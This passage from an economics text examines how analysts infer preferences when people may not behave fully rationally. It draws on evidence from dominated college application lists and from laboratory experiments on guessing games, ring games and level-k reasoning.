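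| | Truth-telling | Stability | Stability and undominated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 3 | −2.1 km | 1.0 km | 0.8 km |
| School 8 | 1.6 km | 4.5 km | 4.3 km |
| School 10 | 7.8 km | 7.3 km | 6.4 km |
| School 11 | 5.4 km | 7.3 km | 5.6 km |
| Students whose school the model predicts | 22% | 38% | 33% |
| Average probability of the observed order of the top two choices | 55% | 62% | 60% |

The largest disagreement of practical interest is over School 8, a small school with strong mathematics results that 61% of students left off their lists. Under the truth-telling assumption, every omission is a sign of dislike. But School 8 would have admitted about three quarters of the students, so most of those who omitted it are unlikely to have thought they couldn't get in. Many were probably sure of a place at a school higher on their list and saw no reason to add another.

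The evidence against truth-telling is weaker for School 11, which had the best results and the highest cutoff. Adding the information from the lists lowers the stability estimate there from 7.3 to 5.6, close to the truth-telling estimate.

Fack and colleagues do not present estimates based on undominated lists alone, because stability passed the test described below. They add that the ranges were wide and relatively uninformative. The ranges were wide partly because students left schools off their lists. For example, 61% of students did not list School 8, so without further assumptions about tastes, the share who prefer it to any other given school can be narrowed only to a range at least 61 percentage points wide.

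The stability method requires that students' points not depend on tastes the analyst can't see. The national exam helps by providing a separate measure of ability. The low-income bonus helps too, because it gave even students with weak grades a free choice of schools.

If students were truthful, the first two columns of estimates would differ only by chance, but a Hausman test rejects this at the 1% level. A second test checks whether any set of preferences fits both the stable outcome and the order of schools on the lists. It does not reject stability at the 5% level, though tests of this kind are conservative and may miss real violations. Both tests depend on the assumed form of students' tastes.

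The comparison of predictions is more persuasive. The estimates that assume stability have an advantage in predicting where students go, since they are based on that information. But they also predict the order of schools on the lists better than the estimates that assume truth-telling, even though those are based on the lists themselves.

### Do applicants avoid dominated lists?

Researchers can rarely tell whether a list is dominated, because only the applicant knows their true preferences. They have found an exception in countries where applicants can list the same course with and without funding, since almost everyone should prefer to have the funding.

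In Hungary, about 100,000 people a year apply for bachelor's programmes through a central office. The application fee depends on the number of programmes listed, so an applicant who lists a programme without a tuition waiver can add the version with a waiver at no extra charge. Listing only the version without the waiver, or ranking it above the version with one, is dominated if applicants care only about their own place and what it costs. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants gave up the chance of a waiver in this way.

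Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found similar behaviour among applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. The three had designed the admission system so that applicants could not gain by misstating their preferences (Hassidim and colleagues, 2017, *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match*).

*Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) uses 2007 applications to colleges in Victoria, Australia. Many courses had a full-fee version, at about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, and a reduced-fee version, at about 7,000. Applicants could list up to 12 courses, so the study excludes those who listed 12, since they may have left out a course for lack of space. It counts only omissions of the reduced-fee version. The order of the two versions did not matter, because an applicant could receive one offer of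 each kind.

| Country | Applicants examined | Dominated lists | Share of these that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | College applicants | 11% | 12.3% to 18.7% |
| Israel | 672 psychology applicants | 19% | 2% to 8% |
| Australia | 2,915 who listed a full-fee course with a reduced-fee version | 35% | 1% to 20% |

The last column gives ranges because researchers have to guess where the applicant would have ranked the missing option. The Australian rate looks high partly because few people list full-fee courses. Among the 27,922 applicants who listed fewer than 12 courses, 3.6% made the mistake, and at most 0.72% got a different outcome because of it.

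These figures are minimum rates of dominated choice, since researchers can't tell from the lists alone when someone has ranked two universities in the wrong order. They can detect more kinds of mistakes in laboratory experiments, because they set the participants' preferences.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

Artemov and colleagues argue that most of these mistakes leave applicants almost as well off. An applicant who has almost no chance of a funded place loses almost nothing by leaving it out. If so, mistakes should become more common when funding is harder to get, and they do. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that dominated choices in business, law and the social sciences more than quadrupled after Hungary sharply cut the number of waivers in those fields in 2012. They also found that the same applicant made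 more mistakes with programmes whose waivers were more selective.

The Australian applicants submitted a preliminary list, learned their exam scores and could then revise it. The revised lists had more omissions of reduced-fee courses, but fewer that changed the outcome. This is hard to explain by misunderstanding of the system alone, since learning how it worked should have reduced both the total number of omissions and the number that changed the outcome.

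Such lists are consistent with the rationalizable-action model. An applicant who is certain of not getting a waiver is indifferent about where to list it, so even a reversed list is a best response to some belief. But the lists contradict the additional assumption that applicants avoid weakly dominated choices. The analyst needs that assumption to learn anything from the order of a list.

The argument is weaker for Hungary, where many applicants believed options were tied when they were not. Dominated choices that changed the outcome cost applicants $6,600 on average. Across all dominated choices, including those that changed nothing, the average cost was between about $800 and $1,200, when a year's minimum wage was about $4,000 in 2013. Many applicants must have been too pessimistic about their chances or misunderstood the procedure. In Australia, too, among applicants with the same admission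 score, those with lower scores on a general ability test omitted more reduced-fee courses.

Recent studies also suggest that information affects the lists applicants submit. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, find that cheap, personalised information on the application platform substantially reduces mistakes. Kovač, Neilson and Raith (2026), in *College Application Choices in a Repeated Deferred Acceptance (DA) Setting*, study Croatia, where applicants see hourly updates and can change their lists, and find that bad news about their chances makes applicants more likely to do so. In an earlier version, Kovač and colleagues (2025) report that many applicants list safer programmes above more ambitious ones, and that about a quarter could improve their lists just by reordering them. Because a list of this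 kind can keep the applicant from getting a better place, it is not a harmless near-tie.

### What mistakes mean for inference

Suppose an applicant truly prefers four colleges in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and every college but the first would admit them. Of the 65 lists they could submit, including an empty one, 21 lead to college 2. One of these is 2, 4, 3, 1. An analyst who assumed this list was undominated would get four of the six comparisons between colleges wrong. An analyst who instead assumed stability would infer only that the applicant prefers college 2 to colleges 3 and 4, which is correct.

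Artemov and colleagues generalize this result by letting applicants use any lists whose expected loss becomes negligible as the market grows. Nearly every applicant may then submit a dishonest list, possibly with colleges in the wrong order. But under their conditions on large markets, nearly everyone still gets the best college open to them, which is nearly always the one they would have gotten if all lists had been honest.

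Mistakes that worsen an applicant's outcome do violate stability, but the ones that researchers can identify affect few people, between 1.4% and 2.1% of applicants in Hungary. An analyst who assumes stability would misread those applicants' preferences, while one who takes the lists as true preferences may also misread applicants whose mistakes didn't change their outcome.

The choice of assumption matters most for policies that open selective colleges to new applicants. Artemov and colleagues simulate a policy change in an artificial market with 1,800 applicants, 12 colleges and 1,500 places. Applicants leave colleges beyond their reach off their lists, and a new policy then gives disadvantaged applicants priority over everyone else. Fack and colleagues do not simulate a policy change for Paris in their 2019 article.

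An analyst who assumes that everyone will submit the same list as before predicts the wrong result for about 40% of applicants. Estimating preferences under truth-telling and then simulating the new policy lowers the error rate to 25%. Estimating them under stability lowers it to 4.5%, or to 7.7% when some of the simulated mistakes leave applicants worse off. The first two methods also understate how much disadvantaged applicants gain, because they treat colleges that used to be out of reach as ones these applicants did not want.

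## Laboratory tests of whether people avoid dominated actions

Experimenters set the payoffs in the laboratory, so they can test whether people avoid dominated actions and expect others to do the same more directly than is possible with school and college admissions.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best-known of these experiments, everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so there is no good reason to guess higher. If nobody does, two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, and repeating it indefinitely leaves only 0, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

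The dominance here is weak. With 16 players, 80 is a best response for a player who is certain that everyone else will guess 100, because it wins outright. If the others all guess low, 80 and 66.7 both lose and pay nothing. Strict dominance excludes none of the whole numbers from 67 to 99. To rule them out, the observer has to assume that people also avoid weakly dominated choices, as with bids in English auctions.

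In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13. In the first round, 10% guessed above 67, nobody guessed 0, and the average was 36.7. The best guess would have been about 25.

Most guesses therefore survived at least one round of deletion, but Nagel doubted that people were deleting dominated guesses. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the numbers people reach by starting from 50, the average of random guesses, and taking two-thirds once or twice. Other groups had to guess four-thirds of the average, a game in which no guess is dominated, and their guesses also clustered around one or two steps from 50. People who reason this way in the two-thirds game avoid dominated guesses, perhaps without noticing that any exist.

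### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that separate the rounds of reasoning more clearly. Four players form a ring, and each chooses a, b or c. Each player's earnings depend on their own action and that of the next player in the ring, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a dominant action, so player 3 can predict it. Player 2 can then predict player 3's response, and player 1 can predict player 2's.

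Each subject plays two such games in all four roles and learns the results only at the end. The two games differ only in player 4's earnings. In the first game, player 4 always earns $4 more from a than from b, and $6 more from a than from c. The second game has the same three rows of earnings in a different order, which makes c dominant. The table shows what each of the other players earns if the next player in the ring chooses correctly.

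| Role | Earnings from a, b and c in the first game | Earnings from a, b and c in the second game | Correct choices | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | a is always best | c is always best | a, then c | 1 |
| Player 3 | $20, $16, $0 | $8, $18, $16 | a, then b | 2 |
| Player 2 | $14, $20, $0 | $18, $8, $16 | b, then a | 3 |
| Player 1 | $20, $8, $12 | $8, $0, $18 | a, then c | 4 |

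The earnings tables of players 2 and 3 do not change between the two games. Player 2's only reason to switch from b to a is that player 3 will respond to the change in player 4's earnings. A subject who expects player 3 to be rational, but does not consider what player 3 expects of player 4, has no reason to switch. The number of roles in which a subject responds correctly, counting back from player 4, therefore measures how many rounds of reasoning the subject performs.

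This inference needs an assumption beyond rationalizability. Every action of players 1, 2 and 3 is a best response to some belief, so a subject who performs only one round could hold different beliefs in the two games and make the correct choices by luck. Kneeland assumes that subjects who do not reason as far as player 4 have no reason to change their beliefs when only player 4's earnings change.

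Of Kneeland's 116 subjects, 93% reached at least level 1, 71% at least level 2, 44% at least level 3, and 22% level 4. Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists each subject's choices. Only six subjects chose a dominated action as player 4, each in one of the two games, and five of the six had not passed a short quiz on the rules.

Later researchers have questioned the assumption about beliefs. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) cites a 2016 experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three-quarters of subjects changed their actions between two identical ring games. Some of the switching that Kneeland observed may therefore have been unrelated to player 4's earnings. Without the assumption, a subject's choices show only the highest level of rationality consistent with them. The test of whether people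 avoid dominated actions is unaffected, because player 4 needs no beliefs about the other players to avoid one.

### Level-k thinking

Economists call rules like Nagel's steps from 50 "level-k thinking". An L1 thinker treats all of the other player's actions as equally likely and best-responds. An L2 thinker best-responds to L1, an L3 thinker to L2, and so on. This is different from level-*k* rationality, which allows any action that survives *k* rounds of deletion. In a two-player game, an L2 thinker's action always survives two rounds, but many other actions usually do too.

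Nagel's game cannot separate level-k thinking from deleting dominated guesses. Someone who deletes every guess above 66.7 and treats the rest as equally likely expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, as an L2 thinker does. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) uses 16 games designed to tell the two apart. Two players have different limits on their guesses and different targets, and each earns more the closer their guess is to their target times the other's guess, so dominance is strict.

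Suppose a player may guess from 300 to 900 and has a target of 1.3, while the partner may guess from 300 to 500 and has a target of 1.5.

| Assumption about the player | What the player expects of the partner | Player's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 rationality | Anything from 300 to 500 | 390 to 650 |
| L1 thinking | 400 on average | 520 |
| Level-2 rationality | Anything from 450 to 500 | 585 to 650 |
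| One round of deletion, then equal chances | 475 on average | 617.5 |
| L2 thinking | 500 | 650 |

The partner's guesses below 450 are dominated because the player cannot guess below 300, and 1.5 times 300 is 450. An L2 thinker ignores this and reasons that an L1 partner would like to guess 900, which is 1.5 times 600, but can guess at most 500.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play all 16 games without feedback. Forty-three of them made guesses that exactly matched a single rule in at least seven games, which is very unlikely to happen by chance because each game had hundreds of possible guesses. Of these 43, 20 were L1 thinkers, 12 were L2, three were L3 and eight played the equilibrium. None followed a deletion rule.

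The other 45 were harder to classify. For 31 of them, fewer than 20% of guesses were dominated, compared with 38% for random guessing. For the remaining 14, the share was at least 20%. People thus seem to avoid dominated actions less reliably when they must calculate which ones are dominated than when they can compare two rows of a table.

In separate sessions, Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained 148 people to play against a computer that followed a known rule. Most could learn any of the rules, but they found the deletion rules hardest, even harder than equilibrium. This helps explain why so few untrained people used deletion. Still, an L1 thinker's choices are consistent with one round of deletion and an L2 thinker's with two, whatever their reasoning, so the rarity of deletion matters less to an analyst.

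### Caring about more than money

An experimenter controls how much money people earn, but not how they feel about it. Suppose player 4 in the first ring game expects player 3 to choose c. By choosing b instead of a, player 4 gives up $4 and raises player 3's earnings from nothing to $16. A generous person might do this, and the choice would be dominated in dollars but not in terms of what that person wants. (Risk aversion is not a problem here, because the dominant action pays more in every case.)

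Chen and colleagues removed this motive in an experiment with 293 students in Taiwan. The students played ring games against computers and against the recorded choices of other students, whose earnings they could not affect. With each type of opponent, more than 97% chose the dominant action in both games when they were player 4.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford had people play against each other, but they argue that altruism and spite probably had little effect on guesses that exactly match the rules, which are for players who care only about their own earnings. They also prove that in their games, an L1 thinker's best guess doesn't depend on attitude to risk. Neither argument applies to people whose guesses fit no rule well.

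### Doubts about the other players

A subject who stops after one round of reasoning may be unable to go further, or may doubt that the others are rational. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, show that a little doubt is enough to produce this behavior. Suppose player 3 is 80% sure that player 4 will take the dominant action, and thinks player 4 will otherwise pick the row containing a lucky number, 6. In the second game, b pays player 3 $18 if player 4 is rational and $2 if player 4 picks the lucky row, while c pays $16 in both cases. Player 3 therefore chooses c, and would choose b only if more than 87.5% sure that player 4 is rational.

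This subject plays a in the first game and c in the second, so counting the rounds of elimination that the subject's actions survive gives level 1. Yet the subject responded to player 4's earnings, unlike someone who plays the same action in both games. In Kneeland's data, Friedenberg and colleagues found evidence that 47% of the subjects at level 1 or 2 reasoned beyond their assigned level in this way.

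Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, repeated the test with 295 students and new ring games with four actions per player. Limited ability could not explain the level reached by 60% of the 267 students they could classify. Against the choices that people actually made, the 44 students who completed all four rounds would have earned £13.31 on average, while the 89 doubters who showed equally deep reasoning but completed fewer rounds would have earned £14.61.

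These patterns could be mistakes, so Friedenberg and Kneeland compared two versions of their games. The versions differ only in the earnings of the player with a dominant action, and the correct choices are the same in both. If people made random errors around the correct choices, their behaviour should not differ between versions. But 11% of the classified students completed all four rounds in one version and 22% in the other. Doubts about the other players can explain this difference, because changing those earnings affects which mistakes people might expect from the player with the dominant action.

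Chen and colleagues tried to remove the doubts by telling subjects that the computers would try to earn as much as possible, would expect everyone else to do the same, and would expect everyone to know this about them. Subjects in the roles of players 1, 2 and 3 chose correctly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than in play against recorded human choices. Even so, 38% of subjects in the role of player 1 chose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff in both games, a pattern that four rounds of reasoning would not produce. Evidently, some people find the reasoning too hard or do not believe the experimenter.

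A person's measured level also depends on the game, so an analyst can't assume that levels measured in one game will hold in another. Even against computers, only 38% of Chen and colleagues' subjects had the same level in ring games and guessing games, about six percentage points more than if levels in the two games had been unrelated. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of game can distort the measurement enough to invalidate it. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, object that reported levels mix how deeply people reason with what they believe about their opponents.

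### Experience

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In the two-thirds game, the median guess in each group fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. A guess of 8 survives six rounds of deletion, so the players might seem to have learned to reason much more deeply.

Nagel found that players did not reason more steps ahead in later rounds. The most common guess in each round was about two steps below the previous average, just as the first guesses had often been one or two steps below 50, so guesses fell because the average they started from fell. Nagel's explanation is that players who aimed too high relative to the previous average aim lower next time, and those who aimed too low aim higher. About 73% of the changes went in the predicted direction.

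An observer who saw only the fourth round of play would greatly overestimate how many rounds of deletion the players performed. This is why Kneeland gave players no feedback during play, as did Costa-Gomes and Crawford in their experiment. The results describe people new to a game, so they are a better guide to a first college application than to a market where firms have competed for years.

### How many rounds to assume

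The table shows, for the two ring-game experiments that report levels, the share of all subjects whose choices were consistent with each number of rounds.

| Experiment | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeland | 93% | 71% | 44% | 22% |
| Friedenberg and Kneeland | 91% | 46% | 17% | 15% |

Part of the difference may be because Kneeland's classification allows for an occasional mistake, while Friedenberg and Kneeland's does not. In both studies, it is much safer to assume that people complete the first round than the second, and few people complete all four.

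An analyst who assumes *k* rounds usually assumes them for everyone in the game, and the rates at which whole groups satisfy them are even lower. If Kneeland's subjects were paired at random, both members would satisfy one round in 86% of pairs, two rounds in 50% and four rounds in 5%.

Assuming more rounds of elimination narrows the identified set, as in the entry games, but the narrower set may exclude the true value. Suppose each firm faces a rival that is sure to enter, the true competition effect is 0.5, and monopoly profits are again spread evenly between −1 and 1. If 71% of firms anticipate the rival's entry and the rest ignore it, firms enter about 32% of these markets, rather than the 25% they would enter if all anticipated it. An analyst who assumes two rounds concludes that the competition effect is 0.36. One who assumes a single round correctly concludes only that it is at least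 0.36.

The same problem affects a principal who learns utilities by paying agents, because the method needs two rounds. In the stag hunt, paying one hunter to hunt hare should reveal that the second hunter needs 0.6 to hunt stag. If the second hunter thinks there is a 20% chance that the first will hunt stag anyway, the search ends at 0.42 instead. The principal could reduce this error by making the promised payment easy to see and understand, or by choosing agents who have already watched others accept such payments.

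One round is therefore a reasonable default when people can easily see which actions are dominated. It is less safe when they have to work this out, as in the two-person guessing games or the college admissions systems where many applicants submitted dominated lists. Then the analyst can allow for a share of dominated choices and check how much the conclusions change.

A second round is more plausible when the others' dominant action is obvious and a player would lose little by being wrong about them. An analyst who knows the payoffs can calculate how sure the player must be. In Kneeland's second game, player 3 needed to be 7/8 sure of player 4. Higher stakes may not make a second round much more plausible. Executives might think harder about an important decision than students do about a game, but as Friedenberg and colleagues point out, they may still doubt each other's rationality because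 of past experience.

The experiments give little support for assuming full rationalizability among newcomers when the prediction depends on many rounds of eliminating dominated actions. The prediction may still be accurate for experienced players, as it nearly was in the fourth round of play in Nagel's experiment. But that accuracy comes from experience correcting players' forecasts, so the analyst might as well assume equilibrium and defend that assumption directly.
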